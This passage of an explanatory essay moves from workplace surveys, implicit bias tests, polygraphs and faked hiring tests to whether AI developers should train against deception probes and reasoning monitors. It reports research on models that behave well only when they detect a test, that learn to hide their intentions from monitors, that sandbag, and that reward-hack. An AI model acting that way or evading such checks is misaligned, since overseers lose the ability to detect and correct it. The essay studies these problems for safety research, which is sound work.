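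Attitudes look more useful when companies study groups. In *Business-unit-level relationship between employee satisfaction, employee engagement, and business outcomes* (2002), James Harter, Frank Schmidt and Theodore Hayes examined 7,939 business units, such as shops and bank branches, in 36 companies. Units whose staff were more engaged, meaning involved in and enthusiastic about their work, tended to have more satisfied customers, higher productivity and profit, fewer accidents and lower turnover of staff. After corrections, engagement correlated 0.33 with customer satisfaction and 0.17 with profit. Averaging answers across a branch cancels out much of the individual variation.

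The surveys came from Gallup, which sells them and employed Harter, and that is a reason to want independent confirmation. Harter and his co-authors suggest that managers who raise satisfaction may improve results, but they found a correlation across units, and a profitable branch may simply be a nicer place to work. The correlation also can't be applied to individuals. An engaged branch may do well because its staff help each other, in which case its least engaged member could still be the best at the job.

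### When the measure changes but the conduct does not

An employer who targets an attitude to improve conduct needs evidence that changing the attitude changes conduct, not just that the two are correlated. Leon Festinger, the psychologist known for the theory of cognitive dissonance, complained in his 1963 address *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change* that hardly anyone had studied whether people whose attitudes changed went on to act differently.

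Many studies have examined one version of the question using implicit measures, which are tasks meant to pick up an attitude without asking about it. In the Implicit Association Test, for example, a person sorts faces and words as quickly as possible, pressing one key for white faces or pleasant words and another for Black faces or unpleasant words. The pairings then swap, and researchers treat a difference in speed between the two pairings as a sign of bias. Researchers hoped that such a test would be harder to fake than a questionnaire, and that reducing the bias would reduce discrimination.

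*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The studies tried many ways of shifting scores on implicit measures, from showing people examples that contradict a stereotype to threatening their self-esteem. Some worked, but the effects were often smaller than 0.3 standard deviations. Effects on behaviour were generally trivial, and a mediation analysis found that changes in implicit scores did not account for the changes in behaviour.

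The evidence does not rule out an effect of implicit attitudes on behaviour. Medical Xpress (2019) quotes Lai's own caution that most of the studies used brief interventions on university students, and that the data don't show which of the possible explanations is right. One possible explanation is measurement noise. Replication Index's *Defund Implicit Bias Research* (2020), a blog post by a critic of the field, cites a study in which several hundred people retook implicit tests within a few days, and their two scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.30. Scores this unstable would make a real link to behaviour hard to detect.

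Another possibility is that some procedures changed how people performed the task without changing their attitudes. Forscher and colleagues report that procedures that taxed people's mental resources were among the most effective at changing the scores. Tiring or distracting people is unlikely to change their view of another race, but it could easily affect how they sort words under time pressure.

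These experiments show that scores can improve without the change in behaviour that people hoped would follow. An organisation that rewarded staff for lower bias scores would therefore have to check its hiring decisions to know whether they had become fairer, even if the scores had fallen for years. The participants gained nothing by improving their scores, so the results do not show what effect incentives would have.

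### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Employers care about some attitudes and intentions mainly because a very small number of people have dangerous ones. American government agencies, for example, use the polygraph to look for spies among their staff. It records heart rate, breathing and other bodily responses while the person answers questions, and an examiner looks for signs of deception.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence. It describes accuracy with an index that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect, and can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person. The median in 52 sets of laboratory data was 0.86. The National Research Council then worked out what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, of whom 10 were spies, with a polygraph that had an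 accuracy of 0.90, slightly better than the laboratory median. The agency can choose how suspicious a chart must look before someone fails:

| How the agency sets the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent employees who fail | Innocent employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most of the spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| To accuse few innocent people | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

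In the top row, the test catches 80% of the spies and wrongly fails 16% of the innocent employees. Because there are 999 innocent employees for every spy, only 8 of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, or about one in 200. The stricter setting fails almost no innocent employees, but 8 of the 10 spies keep their jobs and have a passed test on file.

The results depend as much on how rare spies are as on the machine. Suppose police used the same test, at the top row's setting, on 10,000 suspects, half of whom were lying. 4,000 liars and 800 truthful people would fail, so five out of six people who failed would be lying. This is why *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the National Academies' press release for the report, says the polygraph does much better than chance in investigations of a known crime but advises the government not to rely on it to screen a workforce.

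Even 0.90 may be too high for screening, because most of the evidence came from specific incidents or laboratory tasks. The National Research Council called the research as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak". It also questioned the test's construct validity. The machine measures bodily arousal, which can also be high in a truthful person who is very anxious about the test. A guilty person can try to distort the chart, for example by doing mental arithmetic during the harmless questions so that responses to the others stand out less.

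Private employers in the United States used polygraphs widely until Congress banned most such testing in 1988. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) reports an estimate from Senate testimony that wrong results had harmed 400,000 workers a year. Government agencies were exempt, but the Department of Energy later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces false accusations, but it makes each failed test more credible only if spies are more common among those still tested.

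### Tests that people have a reason to fake

The satisfaction and engagement studies mostly used surveys that had no consequences for the people answering. Hiring tests do have consequences, and psychologists have studied them closely. In a 1999 meta-analysis of experiments, Viswesvaran and Ones found that people told to make a good impression could raise their personality test scores by between half a standard deviation and nearly a whole one. Half a standard deviation moves someone from the middle of the group to about the 69th percentile.

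Real applicants seem to exaggerate less than that, though still appreciably. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 33 studies, Birkeland and colleagues found that applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than non-applicants on conscientiousness, but only 0.11 higher on extraversion. The pattern fits faking, since most employers want conscientious workers, but conscientious people may also be more likely to apply. Griffith and colleagues addressed this problem in 2007 by testing the same people as applicants and again later, when nothing was at stake. Between 30% and 50% had inflated their scores as applicants, depending on how large a difference the researchers required to count it as inflation.

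Hogan, Barrett and Hogan reached a more reassuring conclusion in the same year. They followed more than 5,000 people who took a personality test for a job, were rejected, and applied again six months later. These applicants had good reason to try harder the second time, but only about one in twenty improved on any scale. However, they had wanted the job the first time too. If they had already presented themselves as well as they could, the two scores would agree and both would be inflated.

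Faking does the most damage when an employer takes only the top scorers. If a third of applicants inflate their scores by one standard deviation, the rest answer honestly, and the employer accepts everyone above a mark that 10% of honest applicants reach, about 39% of the inflators will pass. They will make up roughly two-thirds of the people accepted.

Integrity tests, which employers use to screen out people likely to steal or break rules, retain some accuracy even though some of them ask directly about past theft and attitudes to it, which makes the desired answer easy to guess. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge et al., 2012) reported corrected correlations of 0.15 with job performance and 0.32 with misconduct at work. Ones and colleagues disputed its methods and defended higher figures. The correlation with misconduct was much stronger when employees reported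 their own misconduct than when the information came from other people or company records. Someone willing to admit to stealing on one questionnaire will probably admit to it on another, so part of the 0.32 may reflect candour.

Employers have tried to correct for faking by adding statements that sound admirable but are true of almost nobody, such as "I have never told a lie", and lowering the scores of people who agree with too many of them. Ellingson, Sackett and Hough tested this in 1999 with people who had taken the same test both honestly and while faking. The correction could lower the group's average, but it did not recover individuals' honest scores, so it did little to help employers choose the right people. Warning applicants that the test can detect faking works slightly better. In a 2003 meta-analysis, Dwight and Donovan found that warnings lowered scores by about 0.23 standard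 deviations, about half the inflation in conscientiousness that Birkeland and colleagues observed.

There is much less research on attitude surveys whose results affect pay or funding, but the pressure to answer favourably can come from someone other than the respondent. English universities compete for applicants partly on the results of a national student satisfaction survey. In 2008 a student at Kingston University recorded psychology lecturers telling a class to give high marks, because a poor ranking would make the students' degrees worth less to employers. The funding council left the department out of that year's results. The students had no bonus to earn and may well have liked the course, but their answers were no longer reliable evidence of whether they did.

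## The arguments for and against rewarding a model's internal states

Some AI researchers want developers to keep measurements of a model's internal states out of training altogether. They expect any such measurement to become weaker evidence once it is used in training, just as a satisfaction survey does once people gain from high scores. Others think that developers who reward only behaviour may never get models they can trust.

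### Three agents that pass the same thousand tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, imagines an agent that has to cross a grid of safe tiles and deadly lava. Researchers test it on 1,000 layouts, all of which have blue guardrails along the safe bridge, but only half the layouts it meets later have them. Three different agents would pass all 1,000 tests. The first avoids lava with or without guardrails. The second has learned to follow guardrails and walks into the lava when they are missing. The third tries to save steps, so it takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut everywhere else.

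The tests can't distinguish an agent that is merely fragile from one that takes advantage of being unobserved. *Misalignment classifiers*, a post about tools that search agents' records for bad intent, points out that a mistake and a deliberate failure can leave the same record.

Santos-Grueiro proves a general limit on what behavioural tests can distinguish. Suppose that the tests cover a limited set of situations, that models can respond to cues that accompany testing, and that two models respond with the same probabilities in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. However many of these tests are run, the results are equally likely from either model, so no analysis of them can identify which model produced them better than guessing would.

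The proof is short because its last assumption is that such a pair of models exists. It does not establish how often ordinary training would produce the bad one. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply when a prompt openly announced an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that someone can build such a model on purpose with standard methods.

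To see what the argument means in numbers, suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is "conditional", meaning that it behaves well only when it detects a test. Otherwise it is "consistent" and always behaves well. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a test result:

$$\frac{P(\text{conditional}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{consistent}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{conditional})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{consistent})}\times\frac{P(\text{conditional})}{P(\text{consistent})}$$

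The starting odds are 5 to 95. If both kinds of model are certain to pass each test, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability is still 5% after a thousand passes.

This result depends on the conditional model never missing a cue. If it fails to recognise one test in a thousand and misbehaves, its chance of passing all thousand is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a clean record lowers the probability from 5% to 1.9%. If it slips in one test in a hundred, a clean record lowers the probability to about two in a million. (Both figures assume that the slips are independent. They won't be if every test contains the same giveaway.)

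Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently a model can behave in tests and in use:

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

Here V is the most that the probability of any kind of action can differ between tests and real use. I is the information, measured with natural logarithms, that the available cues carry about whether the model is in a test or in real use. If the two are equally common and a cue identifies them correctly 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and V is at most 0.1. A model that misbehaved whenever this cue indicated real use would do so 55% of the time in real use, but also 45% of the time in tests, where researchers would soon notice. Developers can therefore weaken the underdetermination argument by making tests harder to tell from real use, without looking inside the model.

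The limit is less reassuring about rare actions, because even one could do great harm. If a model misbehaves only on a cue that appears in one real conversation in 10,000 and never in a test, V is tiny and the tests won't detect the misbehaviour.

### Adding a detector

Now suppose that researchers have a detector that reads activations and flags 80% of conditional models and 5% of consistent ones. If 500 of 10,000 models are conditional, the detector flags 400 of them, along with 475 of the 9,500 consistent models. A flagged model therefore has about a 46% chance of being conditional, and an unflagged one has about a 1% chance. As with the polygraph, more than half of those flagged are consistent, but the developer still learns more from one reading than from a thousand passed tests.

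If developers train models to avoid being flagged, some conditional models may stay conditional and stop setting off the detector:

| Share of conditional models the detector flags | Chance that a flagged model is conditional | Chance that an unflagged model is conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, before anyone trains on it | 46% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 24% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the detector flags both kinds of model equally often, so its result can't distinguish them. The table assumes that training changes only what the detector picks up, not how many models are conditional. The dispute is largely about whether that assumption is right.

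Underdetermination is a good reason to examine internal states, but it doesn't show that developers should reward them or that internal evidence will be clear. Santos-Grueiro notes that researchers have not yet established which internal features go with reliably good conduct and which belong to a shortcut that works only in tests. The Alignment Research Center has tried to avoid having to identify motives. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a model whose actions lead to good sensor readings, either because things have gone well or because someone has tampered with the sensors. The Center hopes to detect when an unusual mechanism produced the readings, without having to define deception first.

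### Keeping the detector out of training

The best-known argument against rewarding internal states comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on the results of any technique they use to examine that method. Developers need these techniques to find out when a model is misbehaving, and he thinks training on their results would teach the model to defeat them.

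Mowshowitz was responding to OpenAI research which found that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning text learned to hide their intentions. He argues that a model caught cheating can improve its reward by stopping, which takes little training to learn. Learning to fool the monitor takes more training but earns more reward, because the model also keeps the reward for cheating. Light training against a detector may therefore improve conduct, and heavier training may undo the improvement while the detector shows no problem.

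He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI and who argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The argument is hard to dispute, but it leaves the proportions unknown, and a flat ban on such training makes sense only if the second effect is large or impossible to check.

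The rule is also harder to follow than it sounds. Suppose a team never adds the detector's score to the reward, but uses the detector to find and repair faulty training tasks that let the model cheat. The faulty tasks that the detector missed stay in use, so the model can still earn rewards for cheating in ways the detector doesn't pick up. OpenAI raised this possibility but had not found evidence of it. Mowshowitz takes it seriously and counts any use of a monitor's results that affects a model as pressure on the monitor. If the rule prohibited all such pressure, developers could never act on a detector's results. However, he also calls the pressure "precious" and tells developers to use it wisely, which seems to allow limited use.

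There is a good argument that acting on a detector's results at the end of training does much less damage than training on them. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, imagines a developer with a list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one whose aims match its developers' intentions. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer uses the test only at the end of training and discards every model that fails, the first one to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned.

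Suppose instead that the developer penalises failure during training, and that every misaligned model needs only a tiny change to its weights to pass. MacDermott expects training to make that change without aligning the models, so the chance would stay at about 10% after a pass. He compares the two approaches to two ways of trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops people in the street, asks them to translate a sentence, and pays the first who can. Bob puts the sentence and the prize on a poster, and people who speak no French look up the answer.

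The 50% figure follows from the assumptions, but the 10% figure is a judgement about what training would do, as MacDermott acknowledges. His example also treats each training method's chance of success as independent. A commenter objected that the methods probably succeed or fail together, because alignment may turn out to be easy or hard in general. If none of them works, the developer could keep discarding models and never get an aligned one. A weak test also helps little. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, passing raises the chance that a model is aligned to only about 2%.

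A held-out detector is also useful only if somebody acts on it. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts that readings of a model's internals would persuade people to take strong and expensive action. A company might well release a model that the detector had flagged if the model's behavioural record was clean. Redwood Research sees other uses for a detector, such as developing methods for removing misalignment. It even allows for training against the detector, which it expects to be more useful the more robust the detector is.

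### Behaviour is a proxy too

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, thinks the ban is premature. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that some kinds of good conduct may be easier to specify in terms of a model's internals, such as acting for the right reasons rather than only because it knows someone is watching. This is the most direct argument for rewarding internal states. During training, a reward for behaviour gives the same score to a model that behaves well only when watched as to one that always behaves well, so it does not favour the consistent model.

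Nanda also accuses the other side of "an isolated demand for rigor". All training optimises some proxy, and reward hacking shows that proxies based on behaviour can fail too. Developers accept this risk and try to manage it when they train on behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to forbid them from doing the same with internal states.

The accusation does not apply to the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who objects to training on behaviour for the same reason. The post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) describes his view that rewarding good-looking output solves some problems but makes the remaining ones harder to see. He would rather understand a network well enough to write the right aim into it directly. His position is consistent, but nobody can do this yet, and he has become more pessimistic about the field learning how.

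If developers must train on some proxies, they have to decide which ones are safe to use. Nanda starts from the idea that training favours whatever is easiest to learn. A probe has to be very robust if the model can do well on a task only by evading it. When behaving as intended would work equally well, the probe need only be harder to evade than the intended behaviour is to learn. A probe that discourages cheating on problems the model can solve honestly should therefore stay effective for longer than one that penalises the only way to succeed.

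He is more worried about developers who periodically retrain a probe and keep training the model against it. He expects this to improve the model's conduct more than training against a frozen probe would, but eventually to produce a model that no probe can read. With a frozen probe, he thinks researchers could probably train a new one afterwards. He presents these as guesses. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports one experiment that did not match his guess about retraining, because new probes still worked after training against updated ones.

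Finally, Nanda argues that the ban may be protecting something of little value. He doesn't yet trust any lie detector for language models, and he thinks it is unsettled whether reading a model's internals is useful in audits. If the detector in the table had flagged only 10% of conditional models to begin with, losing it would matter very little.

### Who has to prove what

Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda that this is not an isolated demand for rigour, because the point is to have a held-out detector. He thinks of a model as a sequence in which activations lead to reasoning text, which leads to behaviour. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the activations and reasoning text, but one who trains on activations has no earlier stage to check. If that developer then sees no bad behaviour, the model's internals may just be better hidden.

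This argument does identify a difference between behaviour and internals, but it supports a narrower rule than Mowshowitz's. Under that rule, developers must keep some measure out of training, but not necessarily every internal one. A commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reached the same conclusion. The commenter saw no strong reason in principle to train on behaviour but not on reasoning text, yet thought it very important to keep some test that developers never train on or imitate, with reasoning text as the best candidate.

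Nanda replied that Schoen's "held out detector" covers many different tools. If training defeats simple probes, more complex ones may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A probe for one concept may also fail while a probe for another still works.

Schoen also objects to where the burden of proof falls. He thinks developers adopt any technique that helps their products unless somebody has already shown that it makes models hide things, a burden he calls "completely unreasonable and inverted". He expects that if training on internals seemed to stop reward hacking, a company would use it even without a detector it could trust to check the result.

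Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily show it if models had learned to hide things, and he considers it a priority to find out. He adds that such a result would not be enough to condemn a technique, because the tool the technique broke might not have been useful. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since it can be reasonable to study a method even when it would be unreasonable to use it on a leading model before the study is finished.

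How reassuring that is depends on how easily research turns into practice. Nanda believes that changing leading developers' training systems would be so inconvenient that nobody will do it unless they expect large gains. Another commenter thought that adding a probe would take a few days.

### When a worse detector might be worth it

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* is a reply to MacDermott that uses the same arithmetic to reach a less definite conclusion. The odds that a model which passes a test is aligned are

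$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}$$

Training on the test will usually reduce the fraction of misaligned models that the test catches, because more of them learn to pass. It may also make some models aligned that would otherwise have been misaligned. Training on the test is worthwhile if the second effect is larger.

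In the earlier example, a developer who keeps the detector out of training and discards every flagged model has a 1.1% chance of choosing a conditional model. Even if training against the detector makes it useless, training does better if it makes nearly four in five of the conditional models consistent, since that would bring their share down from 5% to below 1.1%. With MacDermott's figures, training would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50% to do better.

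However, the developer might not be able to tell how many of the conditional models training has reformed. Hardly any model sets off the detector after training, whether four in five of them have been reformed or none have. To find out, the developer needs another measure that training has not affected, as Schoen requested.

The cost of training matters too. Only 18 of MacDermott's 100 models pass the test, so a developer would need between five and six training runs on average to get one that does. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* supposes that a run costs $10 billion. A company that can afford only one run may release the model even if it fails. The held-out test would then have little influence on the release decision, and a better chance of alignment at the first attempt would be worth more.

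Some proxies are also safer to use early in training. A weak model may be unable to fool a test that a stronger one could fool easily, so training on that test early might shape the model's aims before it can fake them. Other proxies do harm at any stage. If developers reward a model for confessing to few mistakes, an honest model with minor faults will score worse than a dishonest one that admits nothing.

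*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes using some proxies in training and keeping others for evaluation. This works only if the two sets fail in different ways. If a model that learns to evade the training probe usually evades the evaluation probe too, the evaluation probe is not an independent check. This is an obvious risk when both probes are trained on the same examples at the same layer. A probe and a long behavioural test seem less likely to fail together.

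The post also suggests a more precise response to misbehaviour than a penalty. When a monitor catches a model cheating, a second model could describe what went wrong in general terms and derive a principle from it. Developers would then train the first model to reason with that principle, in the hope that it learns to avoid a whole class of faults, including versions the monitor would miss. The post adds that, with enough different detectors, it might even be fine to train against all of them.

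A commenter objected that only a held-out measure, one not used in training, could show whether rewarding internal states had produced good conduct or well-hidden misconduct. The author replied that parents don't usually skip teaching their children how to behave in some situations just so they can test them later. But parents see their children in thousands of situations that nobody planned as lessons, so they get a held-out measure without trying, while a developer has to set one aside deliberately.

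### Rewards that leave the measured part alone

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models, but he thinks the human brain rewards internal states without the same result. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises his explanation, which is that people's beliefs change when their predictions turn out wrong, while their desires change in response to rewards. Those rewards can depend on beliefs. For example, someone who learns that a friend abroad is ill feels bad without seeing or hearing the friend, and may want to help. Feeling bad does not directly make them believe that the friend is well.

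Byrnes therefore thinks a reward that depends on internals is much safer if it can't change the part of the system that the detector reads. Language models don't meet this condition. Researchers don't know how to separate the weights that hold a model's beliefs from those that hold its desires, if that distinction applies, and ordinary training can change them all at once. One commenter suggested gradient routing, a method that restricts which weights a training signal can change, but it would need the same separation.

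Byrnes doesn't claim that separation would be enough. If the system happens on a deceptive plan that the detector misses, the reward will still strengthen that plan. People do something similar when they avoid feeling guilty by not thinking about the person they have hurt.

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for understanding neural networks, is more optimistic. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) points out that models learn more from their training examples than developers intend. For example, a model trained on correct arithmetic written in the style of a pirate gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to split each training update into recognisable parts, such as "arithmetic" and "pirate speech", and let developers choose which to keep, an approach it calls "intentional design".

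Goodfire says that the obvious method, deleting the pirate part of each update, fails because the examples still reward pirate speech and the model finds another way to produce it. Its principle is therefore to avoid working against what the training data teach. It says that other methods can preserve the arithmetic without the pirate speech, but the essay does not explain them in enough detail to judge whether they work.

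The essay accepts that simply training against a probe teaches a model to fool it. One of Goodfire's solutions is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. While the model is trained to make fewer false claims, the copy processes its answers and the probe is applied to the copy's activations. The model can't raise its score just by changing its own activations, because the probe isn't applied to them.

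Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model may protect the probe, but it changes what developers are rewarding. Because the copy stays the same, the score depends only on the prompt and the answer, like any other reward for observable behaviour. The model could still learn to write false claims that the probe fails to detect in the copy. Developers also lose the direct access to the model's motives that made internal states attractive as a target.

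Goodfire suggests keeping audits trustworthy by using lightweight tools in training and more thorough ones, such as activation oracles, to test the finished model. It calls this and its other proposed solutions hypothetical, and says they would need extensive testing before use on a leading model. It also acknowledges that the tools may share assumptions about how networks represent things, which would limit their independence. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results, so tests by outsiders would be more convincing.

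### Evidence that would count against each side

Mowshowitz's rule would be doubtful if heavy training against an internal detector improved a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and detectors held out of training could still find any remaining misconduct. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a result of this kind with small models, but leaves open whether it would hold under stronger training. The case against the rule would also have to answer Schoen's objection by showing that training had not compromised the held-out detectors too.

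Nanda has said that to make a case against using internals in training, critics would have to show either that a technique had spoiled the evaluation without improving the model, or that it had broken a useful and important tool. At the time, he thought that probes for detecting misuse were the only internal tools that had proved important. If a lie detector worked well in audits, the case for keeping it out of training would therefore be stronger, but developers would also be more tempted to train on it.

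Goodfire's division of tools would fail if training with the ones that take little compute also made the thorough ones miss problems. Byrnes's condition that a system have separate beliefs and desires would look unnecessary if detectors stayed accurate in ordinary language models after heavy training against them. It would look insufficient if a system that met it learned to evade the detectors anyway. MacDermott's pessimism about training rests on the assumption that misaligned models need only a small change to pass, so it would weaken if becoming aligned were the easier change.

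A low detector score can't show whether a model's fault is gone or only hidden, because the score would be low in both cases. Researchers need to know independently which models still have the fault, and the surest way is to introduce it deliberately.

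## Can a model's internal states be measured?

People who argue about training on a detector assume that a detector worth protecting exists. For language models, the detector is usually a linear probe, which is easy to build, but it is much harder to show that it detects a belief or an intention.

### How to build and score a probe

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced one of the best-known probes for deception in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues rebuilt it for Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google, in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). They took about 200 short factual statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and presented each one twice as if the model had said it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.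 The statement was the same both times, so only the instruction could make the activations differ.

At a middle layer, the researchers recorded the activations for each word or word fragment and averaged them into one list of numbers, h. They left out the last five fragments, so that the probe would see "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. The probe then computes

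$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the instruction was the deceptive one. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that make this quantity as small as possible:

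$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

The label y is 1 for a deceptive example and 0 for an honest one. The last term penalises large weights, which help a probe memorise its training examples.

Suppose there were only two activations, 1.2 and 0.4, with weights 2 and −1, and b were −0.5. The total is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. If the instruction was deceptive, this example adds −ln 0.82, or 0.20, to the sum. If it was honest, it adds −ln 0.18, or 1.7, so fitting will adjust the weights to lower the probability.

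The researcher then tries the probe on new texts. Suppose there are ten, and the probe gives them these scores:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five deceptive responses | 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30 |
| Five honest responses | 0.60, 0.40, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 |

If the researcher flags everything above 0.5, the probe catches four of the five deceptive responses, so its recall is 80%. Four of the five responses it flags are deceptive, so its precision is also 80%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 increases precision to 100% but lowers recall to 60%.

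The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The National Research Council used the same measure for the polygraph. Here the deceptive response scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would not change it. A probe is calibrated if its scores are also accurate probabilities, so that about 80% of the responses it scores at 0.8 are deceptive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, checked both properties in their probes for false claims. A probe can lose its calibration when conditions change, such as the share of responses that are deceptive. If a probe was trained on equal numbers of deceptive and honest examples,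 a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a response is deceptive. Where only one response in 100 is deceptive, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%.

### How accurate are probes for deception?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe generalised surprisingly well. Its training examples contained nothing like concealing insider trading or deliberately failing a safety evaluation (sandbagging), yet according to Natarajan and colleagues, its AUC was above 0.96 on tests that included both.

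Natarajan and colleagues tried the same training prompts with Gemma on ten sets of responses, and the results varied greatly. They also trained probes with prompts aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and picked the best probe for each set. Several of the sets come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie.

| Test set | AUC with the original prompts | AUC with the best specialised prompts |
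|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

An AUC of 0.374 is worse than guessing, because in most pairs the probe scores the honest response as more deceptive. The sandbagging result is barely better than chance, although the earlier probe did very well on that kind of test. An auditor therefore can't assume that a probe design will be as accurate on a new model. These results are not a failed replication, because the two projects used different models.

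The scores in the right-hand column are inflated because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how it performed. When they chose a single probe in advance for all ten sets, the average was only 0.721. Luck explains only part of the advantage of specialised probes. When the researchers split each set in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

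Probes trained on part of each test set and tested on the rest had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Something in the activations therefore separates the deceptive responses from the honest ones in nearly every set, but it may differ between sets and need not be deception.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes to find out what matters most in building one, varying the prompts, facts, layers and ways of choosing word fragments. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, and no other choice accounted for more than 3%. They conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of the statement.

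*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) warns that when only the prompt differs between honest and deceptive examples, a probe can learn any difference in style that the prompt causes. The prompts would then matter a great deal even if the probe had learned nothing about intent.

Some results suggest that the probes detect something more general than the style of one prompt. In *Rift* (2026), a probe built on one family of small models, Qwen, detected deception in two other families and worked across different formats and languages. But the models had been told to lie in every case, so they may share a representation of following an instruction to lie, which a model that lies without being told to might not use.

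### What a probe may have found instead

Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that probes could classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. Their statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none contained the word "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not help. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein explain that many properties coincide with truth in a set of simple facts, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe that learned one of these properties would appear to detect truth until someone tested it on statements that were true but lacked the property, or had the property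 but were false.

Natarajan and colleagues found a similar problem with deception. They told Gemma to act as a spokesperson for Boeing and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two fatal crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe with the original prompts flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that the probe flags the truth as deceptive when a role calls for a lie. The same probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

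Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 that a valid psychological measure should agree with other measures of the same property (convergent validity) and should not respond to different properties (discriminant validity). The truth probe lacked convergent validity because its scores for a sentence and for that sentence's negation were inconsistent. The deception probe lacked discriminant validity because it flagged fiction. A probe can have either problem and still score a high AUC on one test set.

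### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Steering, or changing a model's activations to see how its output changes, can test whether the model uses the information a probe detects. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example from grammar. After the word "People", a model should predict "are". If researchers change its representation of the word from plural to singular, it should predict "is".

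The most extensive tests so far come from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that Anthropic's Claude models could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, does not need labelled examples. For each layer ℓ, it measures how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averages this over 1,000 texts:

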